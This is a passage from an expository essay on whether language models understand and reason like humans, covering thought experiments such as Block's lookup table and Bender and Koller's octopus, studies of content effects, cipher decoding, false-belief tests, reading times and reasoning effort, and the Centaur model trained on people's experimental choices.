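Ned Block, another philosopher, imagined a machine in 1981 whose inner workings are plainly nothing like ours. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could talk as sensibly as a person for an hour, yet Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, because its programmers did all the thinking. He concluded that being able to converse sensibly is not enough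 for intelligence, which also depends on how a system produces its replies.

The usual objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a conversation lasts for only 100 of them, or about 75 English words. The number of possible sequences is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

There are far more possible sequences of 100 tokens than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Most of these sequences are gibberish, and Block's machine needs to store only the sensible ones. But even if just two tokens made sense at each point, there would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, conversations to store. To hold them all, a model with a trillion numerical settings would have to fit a billion billion conversations into each setting.

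Block replied that his point was about what intelligence is, so the machine only needs to be possible in principle. That seems right as an answer to anyone who *defines* intelligence as the ability to converse. But the size of the table matters a great deal when we ask what a real machine is doing. A language model can't be looking up whole conversations, so it must compute its replies from something far more compact.

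The model's ability to reply to any of the 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences does not show that it understands anything. ELIZA can also reply to any of them, and it uses a short list of rules. Its rule for sentences that begin "I am" works whatever comes next. A lookup table of short fragments could also continue any text, using only the last two tokens. There are 2.5 billion possible pairs of tokens, so a table with the most likely next token for each pair would fit on a laptop.

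Such a table would soon make mistakes. After "The keys to the cabinet", it would use only "the cabinet" and probably continue with "is". A longer list of rules could fix this mistake and many others. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe a deflationary view, which holds that models depend entirely on such word statistics or, at best, on a wide range of shallow rules. They think this view is wrong as a complete account, though they accept that models memorise some passages word for word and use the statistics of short word sequences. The arithmetic that rules out Block's table does not rule out a very large collection of shallow rules.

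### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked in 2020 what anyone could learn from text alone. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will reply. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

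The deception works as long as A and B keep to their usual small talk. One day A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it has noticed that B tends to praise A's inventions, so it sends praise. Later, A writes that a bear is attacking and asks what to do with a couple of sticks. The octopus fails because it doesn't know what "bear" and "sticks" refer to.

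Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, and these intentions concern things outside language. A model's training text contains only the expressions, which Bender and Koller call form. They argue that the relation cannot be recovered from the expressions alone, so a model trained only on form cannot learn meaning, however much text it is given.

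The bear example hasn't held up well as a forecast about language models. Bender and Koller gave the question to GPT-2 and got useless answers, but an ordinary chatbot now gives sensible advice. They could fairly reply that the octopus had overheard only two people, while a chatbot has learned from wilderness guides and many stories about bears. On their view, such advice is still only form, and A has to connect it with a bear.

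A more serious problem with the argument about the two columns is that the columns are related, since what people intend affects what they write. The small networks that Shai and colleagues trained learned to track a source's hidden states from its symbols alone. This partly answers Bender and Koller. But the symbols would have been the same whether they came from a computer program or from a lighthouse flashing in the same pattern, so the networks learned how the states were related without learning what they were states of. Perhaps text likewise shows how bears, sticks and coconuts are related but not what any of them is. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether learning such relations would be enough for meaning.

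### Two ways to get meaning from text

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that meaning consists mostly of relations among concepts. On this view, which philosophers call conceptual role semantics, knowing what "bachelor" means is largely knowing how it relates to words like "man", "unmarried" and "wedding". They think pointing to things matters less than Bender and Koller suppose, since many meaningful words, such as "unicorn", have nothing to point to. If meaning works this way, a model can learn it from text to the extent that the model's internal states relate to one another in the right ways. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, cite evidence that relations among models' word representations are rich enough to match people's judgements about how concepts are related.

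One difficulty is that the same relations can fit different things. If you know only that A is B's mother and C's grandmother, you can work out that B is probably C's parent, but not which of millions of families this is. Each further fact rules some of them out, and perhaps only the real world would fit all the facts in a model's training text. Even then, a reader who had never seen or tasted a coconut would be missing something about coconuts.

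Thinking, though, seems to depend mostly on relations. To decide whether two sticks are any use against a bear, A has to consider how long and stiff they are, how strong the bear is, and what usually frightens bears. She can do this without ever having seen a bear. So if models represent and use such relations, that would be evidence that they share part of human thought, even if Bender and Koller are right about meaning.

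Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give a different answer in their paper *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They accept that words must connect to things in the world, but deny that each speaker has to make the connection herself. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because he belonged to a community that used it for those trees and included people who could identify them. A language model learns from text in which people used words to talk about things, so its "elm" may refer to elms in the same way.

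Putnam contrasted such cases with an ant that happens to leave a trail in the sand that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has no connection with Churchill, so its trail isn't a picture of him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words, unlike the ant's trail, have the right kind of history.

A parrot that has learned to say "elm" got the word from people who use it for elms, but few of us would say that the parrot is talking about trees. The history of a word is therefore not enough to make a speaker's use of it refer to something. The speaker may also need to intend to use the word as others do, or at least be able to use it more or less correctly in new sentences. Still, reference doesn't require much understanding. Putnam's "elm" referred to elms even though he knew little more about them than that they were trees.

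### Perception and action

Other critics think any learner who only reads misses too much. Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued in 2020 that a child can't learn a language by listening to the radio, so we shouldn't expect a model to learn one from the internet. Children see, touch and move the things people talk about, and they get responses from the adults who look after them. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun argued in 2022 that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence.

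If the radio argument is about learning to produce grammatical, relevant sentences, language models have refuted it. They learned to do this from text alone, although they needed far more words than any child hears. Van Dijk and colleagues cautiously conclude from this that models can show what is learnable in principle from the statistics of text. They also question how limited text is as a source of information about the world. People describe objects and explain how things work, so text contains some of what a child learns by looking, and models learn part of it.

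If the claim is instead that *understanding* requires perception, fluent text doesn't refute it, but critics then need to explain what perception adds. When others suggested putting Searle's Chinese room inside a robot with cameras and moving arms, he answered that the camera would only send more symbols to the man in the room, who wouldn't know that they came from a camera. Many current models accept images as well as text, and the images also reach the network as lists of numbers.

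This is a problem for anyone who accepts Searle's argument but hopes that cameras will help a model understand. If symbols can never lead to understanding, symbols from a camera can't either. If cameras do help, it must be because of how the numbers they produce depend on the world. Text also depends on the world, though much less directly, so the difference between reading about bears and seeing one would be a matter of degree. Action may add something that neither text nor pictures can supply, because a child who pushes a cup off a table finds out what her own push did. Someone who only watches or reads about cups has to infer what a push would do from what other people do.

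### Criteria for what goes on inside

Van Dijk and colleagues propose asking when it is useful to treat a model as if it understands, instead of looking for a hidden fact about whether it "really" does. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they argue that we attribute understanding to other people because doing so lets us predict their behavior without tracing everything that happens in their brains. This approach works well enough for everyday purposes, but it would also apply to Block's machine, since the easiest way to predict its replies would be to assume that it understood the conversation. Anyone who agrees with Block that the machine has only the intelligence of a toaster needs a criterion for understanding that depends on what happens inside a system.

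Beckmann and Queloz start from a view many philosophers share, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three kinds of understanding and describe what researchers would have to find in a model for each.

For Beckmann and Queloz, *conceptual understanding* requires a feature, which is a direction in the space of possible activations that stands for one thing or property. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, their example, should respond to very different descriptions of the bridge, including "San Francisco's most famous landmark". It should respond most strongly to that bridge alone, since otherwise it might just be a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks. The model must also use the feature to produce its output, which researchers can check with an intervention. On some theories of concepts, it must also be possible to apply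 the feature wrongly. Beckmann and Queloz think that models can meet this condition, because training gives a feature a function somewhat as natural selection gives one to a heart. Activating the bridge feature for a different bridge would then be a mistake.

The condition about use excludes some tempting cases. A program that simulates the climate may have no variable for jet streams, but an expert could still find jet streams in its output. Nobody would conclude that the program understands them. Beckmann and Queloz contrast this with a story by the computer scientist Kenneth Li. You and a friend often play the board game Othello by a window and call out your moves. A crow outside can hear you but can't see the board. One day it starts calling out moves, and nearly all of them are legal. On its perch you find two kinds of seed arranged in a grid that matches the position on your board.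 You move some of the seeds, and the crow's next call is legal only in the position you've just made. It would be hard to insist that the crow was merely repeating familiar sounds. (Li and colleagues had found something comparable inside a small Transformer trained on lists of Othello moves.)

*State-of-the-world understanding* requires connections between features that correspond to facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. A more demanding version requires the system to update its representation of the world when the facts change. In the story about Anna's keys, the system would have to represent the keys as being in the basket once Ben has moved them.

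*Principled understanding* requires a compact procedure that covers a whole class of cases. One example is addition on a clock face with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 comes to 13 because you go past the top once. A system could memorise all 12,769 (113 × 113) of these sums without grasping what connects them. A system that has found the rule can correctly answer sums it never saw in training. Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish between applying a rule acquired in training and working out a new one for an unfamiliar problem. We would expect someone who understands arithmetic to do both.

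Block's machine fails at the first stage. If two of its stored conversations describe the same bridge in different words, nothing inside the machine connects them, so altering one would leave the other unchanged. ELIZA's rule for "I am" copies whatever comes next, regardless of what it's about. The criteria can't settle the case of Searle's room as he describes it, because he doesn't say what is in the rule book. It could contain a vast list of replies, or instructions for keeping a record, in symbols he can't read, of who ordered what and whether they ate it. Searle thought this made no difference, but for Beckmann and Queloz the verdict depends on which it is.

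Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models have some mechanisms of all three kinds, alongside memorised passages and shallow rules. They therefore suggest asking which mechanism a model relies on for a particular task, rather than whether language models in general understand. A correct answer about a bridge might come from a feature for that bridge or from a memorised sentence.

Their criteria may be too easy to meet. They say that a tiny network trained only on clock-face addition satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding. If so, it's hard to see why a pocket calculator doesn't understand ordinary addition, since it also has a compact procedure that works on new inputs. One could reply that the calculator's procedure isn't connected to anything else. A person who understands addition also knows that if 47 guests come to dinner and there are only 36 chairs, 11 more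 are needed. On this view, understanding depends partly on how widely a system can apply what it has learned, and the tiny network understands no more than the calculator does.

None of the three criteria requires a system to work as people do. The network in that example learned to add by turning numbers into angles and rotating them around circles. It may have grasped the principle, but not through the steps a person would use.

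## Whether models make human errors and need human effort

The two ways of multiplying 47 by 36 give the same correct answer, but they could differ in the mistakes they produce and the time they take. Psychologists therefore ask whether models and people give the same wrong answers, whether the same irrelevant details mislead them, and whether the same problems take them longest.

Trott argues in *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?* that if a language model behaves like people on some test, exposure to language could be enough to produce that behaviour. This doesn't show that people produce it that way.

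The main difficulty is that the training text is full of human errors. It includes wrong homework, bad arguments, and psychology textbooks that print famous puzzles next to the usual wrong answers. A model that gives the usual wrong answer may have made the mistake for the same reason people do, or it may just be predicting what people write. New puzzles stop a model from recalling a particular answer, but it could still have learned the general pattern of human mistakes. Response times are better evidence in this respect, because people rarely write down how long a question took them.

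### Believable conclusions

People judge the logic of an argument partly by whether they believe its conclusion, which psychologists call a content effect. For example, the argument "All cats are animals. Some animals are black. Therefore some cats are black" sounds fine because its conclusion is true, but it is invalid because the black animals could all be crows. Replacing "black" with "fish" makes the mistake easier to see. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90 per cent of the time.

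In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for the same effect in models. They wrote new problems, keeping the logic fixed while changing the subject matter, so that a problem might agree with common knowledge, contradict it, or use nonsense words. The paper's first version tested only models, and a later one added 985 British participants recruited online. The five models in the later version, including Google's PaLM 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, are now several generations old.

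In the easiest task, people and models chose between two endings for sentences like "If puddles are bigger than seas, then ..." Both did well, and believability did not reliably affect their accuracy. On arguments like the one about cats, believability affected people and all five models, mostly by leading them to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions. People and models also tended to find the same individual arguments hard, even when Lampinen and colleagues compared only arguments of the same kind. This overlap is harder to explain as a general habit picked up from text.

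The researchers also measured each model's confidence as the gap between the probabilities of its best and second-best answers. On both tasks, models were more confident about the problems that people answered faster.

Models matched people less closely on a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To check the rule, you need to turn over D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break it, but most people choose D and 3. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Models also did better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five.

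However, the models' errors differed from people's. Models made the usual human mistake less often, but they were more likely to choose a card like F, which can't break the rule whatever is on the back. Lampinen and colleagues accept that this may point to different processes. They also report that the errors depended partly on how they scored the models' answers, and that some looked more human with another scoring method. I wouldn't put much weight on the errors as evidence either way.

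Lampinen and colleagues offer two explanations for the content effects. Models may have copied bad inferences from people. Or models and people may have developed the same bias separately, because most of what anyone encounters is believable, so believability is a good guide when the logic is hard to follow. Training models on text without the bad inferences could test which explanation is right. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) reports that other researchers have since found content effects with several more rules of logic, but that the mechanism is still poorly understood.

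### A pull towards probable text

Tests designed for people tend to reveal what models and people have in common. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started instead from how models are trained. They reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant to the answer.

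One of their tasks was to decode a simple cipher in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. When it had to reverse a list of words, it was right 97 per cent of the time if the result was a likely sentence and 53 per cent if it wasn't.

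How common the task was also mattered. A shift of 13 places is a popular way to hide spoilers online, and it appears in internet text over 100 times as often as a shift of 12. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something that hadn't been planned from the beginning. With a shift of 12, it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

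If you decode a message by counting along the alphabet, a shift of 12 is no harder than a shift of 13, so these failures suggest that GPT-4 was not using such a general procedure, or was using it badly. The effect of likely answers is less clearly inhuman. Someone who has decoded "Well, it was not exactly pl" will guess some of the remaining letters, and proofreaders miss errors because they see the word they expect. McCoy and colleagues conclude that we shouldn't evaluate models as if they were people, but we can't say which of these errors are peculiar to models until people have done the same tasks.

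The same tendency to favour probable text might also explain some of the content effects, because a believable conclusion such as "some cats are black" is also a more probable sentence than "some cats are fish". This tendency would make a model look human when it judges arguments but strange when it decodes ciphers.

Training for reasoning weakened this tendency but did not remove it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The preview did much better on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely.

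### Altered stories about beliefs

An answer should change when a relevant detail changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. Stories about false beliefs, like the one about Anna's keys, are useful for testing this.

In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 could solve many such stories. In one type, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model has to say what she thinks is inside. Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, responded by altering the stories slightly, for example by making the bag transparent or saying that the character couldn't read. Either change makes the label irrelevant, but GPT-3.5 still tended to answer that she believed the bag contained chocolate. It had apparently learned what usually happens in such stories without keeping track of what the character could see.

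Kosinski then made his test stricter. For each story he added versions in which the character's belief was true and versions with the contents and labels swapped. A model got credit only if it answered all eight versions correctly, so a model following a fixed rule like "trust the label" would get none. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

James Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2 with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs and hints, but it did badly on faux pas, such as a guest insulting curtains without knowing that her host has just bought them. LLaMA2 beat people on faux pas. In follow-up tests, however, LLaMA2 tended to say that the speaker didn't know even when the story suggested that she did, so its earlier right answers had come from a bias. The follow-up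 tests also showed that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker probably knew, but had avoided giving a definite answer when the story didn't state it outright.

In these experiments, the altered versions revealed more than the original scores, but they still can't show that a model solves the stories as people do. A model that passes every variation must be using something that works like a record of who knows what. People might keep that record in another form, or might imagine themselves in the character's place instead.

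### How long readers spend on a word

Reading time measures the effort each word takes. People read at their own pace while a device records how long they spend on each word, and they slow down at words they don't expect. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is. If a model gives "are" a surprisal of 1 bit and "is" 3 bits after "The keys to the cabinet", and each extra bit adds four milliseconds of reading time, readers should spend eight milliseconds longer on "is" than on "are".

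For years, language models that predicted text better also predicted people's reading times better. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler (2023) found that this stopped being true of larger Transformers. Within each of the three model families they tested, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, the larger models predicted text better but reading times worse.

Oh and Schuler traced much of the problem to names and other rare words. A large model is trained on so much more text than an ordinary person reads that it may predict a minor politician's surname from her first name with near certainty, while an ordinary reader slows down. This makes the model a worse guide to how people read. Oh and Schuler also found that Transformers fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, a tiny amount by current standards.

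Previous researchers had taken their forecasts from a model's last layer. In 2025, Tatsuki Kuribayashi and colleagues also converted activations from earlier layers into forecasts, and found that the best of these from large models fitted human reading at least as well as forecasts from small models. So a large model may form more human-like forecasts in its earlier layers than in its last. But a large model also has dozens of layers, which gives it more chances to fit well.

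Expectations about upcoming words can't fully explain why some sentences are hard to read. In "While Anna bathed the baby played in the hall", most readers first take Anna to be bathing the baby and have to reconsider at "played". Kuan-Jung Huang and colleagues (2024) timed 2,000 people reading sentences like this. Surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is according to a language model, badly underestimated how much readers slowed down and failed to predict which types of sentence were hardest. A model can assign "played" a low probability, but the slowdown predicted from that probability doesn't include the time a person needs to reinterpret the sentence.

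### How much models write before they answer

Models that write out a chain of thought, known as reasoning models, provide another measure of effort: the number of tokens in it.

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), de Varda and colleagues gave people and models seven types of problem, ranging from arithmetic to puzzles about how one coloured grid turns into another. Within each type, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generally used more tokens on the problems that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) gives the average correlation as 0.57. Across the seven types, people's average response times and the model's average token counts correlated at 0.97. Arithmetic took the least time and the fewest tokens, and the grid puzzles took the most of both. Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, told MIT News in *The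 cost of thinking* that the match was striking because developers don't care whether their models solve problems as people do.

The figure of 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only seven averages. But the correlation of 0.57 still needs explaining, since it accounts for about a third of the variation in the logarithm of people's response times.

*Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found that the token counts of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, tracked people's response times on problems that ask for the best explanation of some facts, even after adjusting for question length. Length could otherwise explain the link, since long questions take people longer to read and give models more to write about. In this study, question length and response time had a correlation of 0.67.

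Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that a correlation doesn't show that the same things cause people and models to take longer. When they changed GPT-OSS-120B's effort setting, its accuracy hardly changed on five of six tasks, and the model wrote at length about problems as trivial as 2 + 2. They suspected it had simply learned to be wordy.

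*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) argues that systems that differ inside can still divide their effort in similar ways if each has adapted to the task. For comparison, a walker and a cyclist both slow down on steep hills. Their times on a hundred roads would correlate well, but you would learn about the roads and very little about legs or gears. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues now defend the match between human and model effort at roughly this level and don't claim that it reveals a shared procedure.

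Some details of the match are more informative than the overall correlation. Hu and Wang compared pairs of arithmetic problems in which one was harder for a known reason, such as an extra digit or the need to carry. In 47 of 48 comparisons, models wrote more for the harder problem. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the problem was in digits but not when it was in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's token counts had a similar pattern. However, a clear effect in one format and an unclear one in the other doesn't prove that the formats differ. General wordiness wouldn't produce these results, but a worked solution with a carry has an extra step to write down, so the token count may reflect the written method rather than anything happening in the model's layers. De Varda notes that written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the final answer is right.

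A result cited by Hu and Wang suggests that the match with human times depends more on having to solve the problems than on imitating how solutions look. Researchers trained smaller models to copy the written reasoning of larger ones, which had learned through rewards for correct answers. The small models produced text that looked like reasoning, but the average correlation with human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. This counts against the explanation that models might have learned from worked solutions on the internet that hard problems get long answers.

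People and models that find the same problems hard can still behave differently when they get stuck. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the grid puzzles and compared successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle. People's successful attempts took about 27 per cent longer than their failed ones, while models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. People who failed had often given up early. In the fastest quarter of failures, the typical person had changed the grid only 16 times, compared with 79 times in the slowest quarter. Models that failed kept writing, and they used expressions like "wait" and "actually" more often than in successful attempts of the same length.

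The comparison is weakened by having only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the failed and successful attempts at a puzzle come from different models. The contrast was also less clear on problems about relations between things, where each model made only five to eight mistakes. Still, a difference in persistence is plausible. A person who is making no progress has better uses for the time, while training that rewards a model for correct answers may do little to teach it to stop.

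*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) used made-up words and found no general relationship between reasoning models' token counts and people's response times, although one model, OpenAI's o4-mini, showed a trend in the expected direction. How hard a made-up word is for people probably depends on its letters and sounds, but a model receives the word as a few tokens. Token counts may match response times mainly on problems that are hard because they take many steps.

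### When models stop making mistakes

Models make fewer errors each year, which leaves fewer to compare with human errors. Many people answer 10 cents when asked, "A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball?" The correct answer is 5 cents. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* reports that as OpenAI's models grew, they gave the intuitive wrong answer to questions like this more often, much as people do. ChatGPT, which came later, mostly answered them correctly, even when the researchers prevented it from writing out steps.

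The disappearance of an error is weak evidence that the earlier resemblance was superficial. People also stop making some mistakes when they learn more, and we don't conclude that they have stopped thinking like humans. An adult who has learned to distrust the first answer that comes to mind will get the bat-and-ball problem right. A perfect score could come from any reliable method, including a human expert's. To tell whether the models still resemble people, we need to know how they now reach their answers.

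Researchers can make the problems harder, but most people may be completely unable to solve problems hard enough to make a current model err. Researchers would then have to compare the model with experts, and there are fewer of them to test. Researchers can also train a model on people's choices in experiments, as with the model Centaur, but that training rewards human-like errors.

Measures of effort can still distinguish between tasks when a model makes almost no errors. o1 scored 100 per cent when forming acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9 per cent when using the second letter, which is much rarer in text. McCoy and colleagues found that it used far more tokens for the rarer version, a difference that the scores alone would not reveal. Measures of effort also have limits. Han-yu Wang had to leave arithmetic out of the analysis of successes and failures because there were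 no failed attempts to compare.

### Thinking like one particular researcher

Some tasks have no correct answer, so they don't become too easy for models in the same way. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, asked whether a model could learn how one person thinks and apply it to a subject that person hadn't written about.

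The study collected papers by 217 AI researchers and split each introduction into the background, the motivation, the approach and the solution. Models were then given a researcher's earlier papers and asked how she would tackle a problem from her most recent topic. Copying her favourite methods or phrases would work badly because the new topic called for something else, but a model that had learned, for example, that she always starts by questioning how other people measure things could apply that to any topic.

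Models scored slightly higher on most of the five-point scales for consistency with the researcher's thinking when they had seen her own papers than when they had seen someone else's. Another language model gave these scores, so Gu and colleagues also asked three senior PhD students to rate a sample of 100 outputs for each condition.

| What the model had read | Unrelated to the researcher's thinking | Copied her earlier work | Tried to think like her but failed | Succeeded |
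|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, papers on her earlier topics | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, papers on the same recent topic | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |
| Qwen-3-235B, papers on her earlier topics | 11% | 58% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen-3-235B, papers on the same recent topic | 3% | 35% | 60% | 1% |

Smaller models trained on the researchers' papers wrote more like the researchers but reasoned hardly any better, and sometimes worse. Gu and colleagues conclude that models can imitate a researcher's behaviour but can't yet reliably adopt the thinking behind it.

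The test is clever, but it is hard to know what a good score would be. The raters agreed only moderately (0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and the difference between failed and successful thinking can be subtle. Co-authors and reviewers also help to shape a published introduction, which may leave out how the idea really came about. Most importantly, no people took the test. If the researcher's colleagues read the same papers and succeeded 5 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1's 2 per cent would look respectable. A low score also would not necessarily show that a model thinks differently from people, because two people can share most of their thought processes, down to how they carry the 4 in 47 × 36, and still be unable to predict what the other would choose to work on next.

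## Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in experiments

Most language models learn about people's choices only from text that describes them. Binz, Akata and colleagues trained one, Centaur, directly on the choices people made in psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They claimed that it could predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words.

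The training data, called Psych-101, consist of written transcripts of 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. In one experiment, people choose between two lotteries. After the instructions, a line describes lottery N, which pays 4 points four times out of five and otherwise nothing. The next line is "Lottery U offers 3.0 points with 100.0%". The trial ends with "You press" and the participant's choice in double angle brackets, which Centaur has to predict. Here the participant chose U, although N is worth more on average (0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points). Each transcript covers one person's whole session, so on later trials Centaur's input also includes their earlier choices.

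Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model with about 70 billion internal settings. They left all of these unchanged and added small sets of new numbers, called adapters, to its layers:

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

Here X is the list of numbers that enters one part of a layer, Y is the list that comes out, and W is Llama's own grid of settings. Training changes only the two narrow grids L₁ and L₂, and α scales their effect. If W had 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it would contain 64 million numbers, while L₁ (8,000 rows by 8 columns) and L₂ (8 rows by 8,000 columns) would together contain 128,000. Across the whole model, the adapters increased the number of settings by 0.15 per cent. During training, Centaur was scored only on its predictions of the participants' choices, not of the instructions.

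### How well Centaur predicts people

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average surprisal at their choices was 0.44 nats, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama. This means that Centaur typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice a person made, and Llama 56 per cent.

They also compared Centaur with 14 specialised models from psychology and statistics, which averaged 0.56. A specialised model is usually a short formula for one kind of task. For example, a standard model of how people play slot machines keeps an estimate V of what each machine pays and corrects it after every reward r:

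new V = V + k(r − V)

The number k measures how fast the player learns. If k is 0.5, a win of 1 point raises an estimate from 0.5 to 0.75. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialised models. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that psychologists usually fit these models to each person separately, whereas Binz and colleagues used the same parameter values for all participants. Centaur could therefore adjust its predictions after a participant's first few cautious choices, while a formula's k stayed the same even for someone who learned slowly.

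Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was a new version of a treasure-hunting game, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. Another had three slot machines, and a third used logic questions based on a law school admission test.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
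| Treasure hunt with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Lower numbers are better, but the rows can't be compared because the tasks offer different numbers of options. The three-machine test is closer to the training data than it sounds, since Psych-101 included games with two machines and games with more than three. The specialised model did little better on this test than guessing, which would score 1.10, but its settings came from a game with two machines. The logic questions are a harder test because Binz and colleagues deliberately kept logical reasoning out of the training data. On six further experiments, Centaur again predicted people better than Llama did, though in one the difference could easily have been due to chance.

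*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) later tested Centaur on new tasks from Psych-201, a successor dataset with 208,021 participants. Training on Psych-101 improved Centaur's predictions on these tasks too, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. But models given ordinary post-training, to follow instructions or to reason, predicted people's choices slightly worse than the same models had before it. In the Qwen family, this gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Reasoning training therefore seems to make models worse at predicting what people choose, even though the length of a reasoning model's written steps often tracks how long people take.

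A model's size may affect how well this kind of training carries over to new experiments. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained 14 smaller models on Psych-101. With large enough adapters, a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the choices of new participants in experiments from its training data as well as their reproduction of Centaur did. But on 18 new experiments, only three of the 14 beat the best model not trained on Psych-101.

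Centaur's activations also predicted brain activity better than Llama's. Binz and colleagues used brain scans of 94 people playing the treasure-hunting game to fit a regression that predicted activity in each brain region from a model's activations. The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex. Binz and colleagues suggest this may be because Centaur is good at predicting choices, which participants made by pressing buttons with their right hands. If so, part of the match comes from predicting which button someone will press, which tells us little about how they decided. For people reading unrelated sentences, Centaur's training improved the correlation by only about 0.007.

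### Does Centaur use the task?

Suppose someone playing two slot machines repeats her previous choice 80 per cent of the time. A predictor that knows nothing about the machines can give a repeat 80 per cent, and its average surprisal will be

0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats

A predictor that gives each machine a 50 per cent chance of being chosen scores 0.69. You can therefore predict people's choices fairly well without knowing what they are trying to do.

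Xie and Zhu argued in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns like this. Centaur still beat the specialised models when they removed the task and left the history of choices, but it did worse on other tasks when they removed the history.

One of Binz and colleagues' checks partly supports this. In an experiment on gambles and another on smaller rewards now versus larger ones later, they showed Centaur each problem separately, without the person's earlier choices. Centaur then predicted choices only as well as the specialised models did. It's reasonable to use someone's earlier choices to predict her next one, since a person who has taken the sure thing nine times will probably take it again. But such a prediction reveals more about her consistency than about how she weighs an 80 per cent chance of 4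 points.

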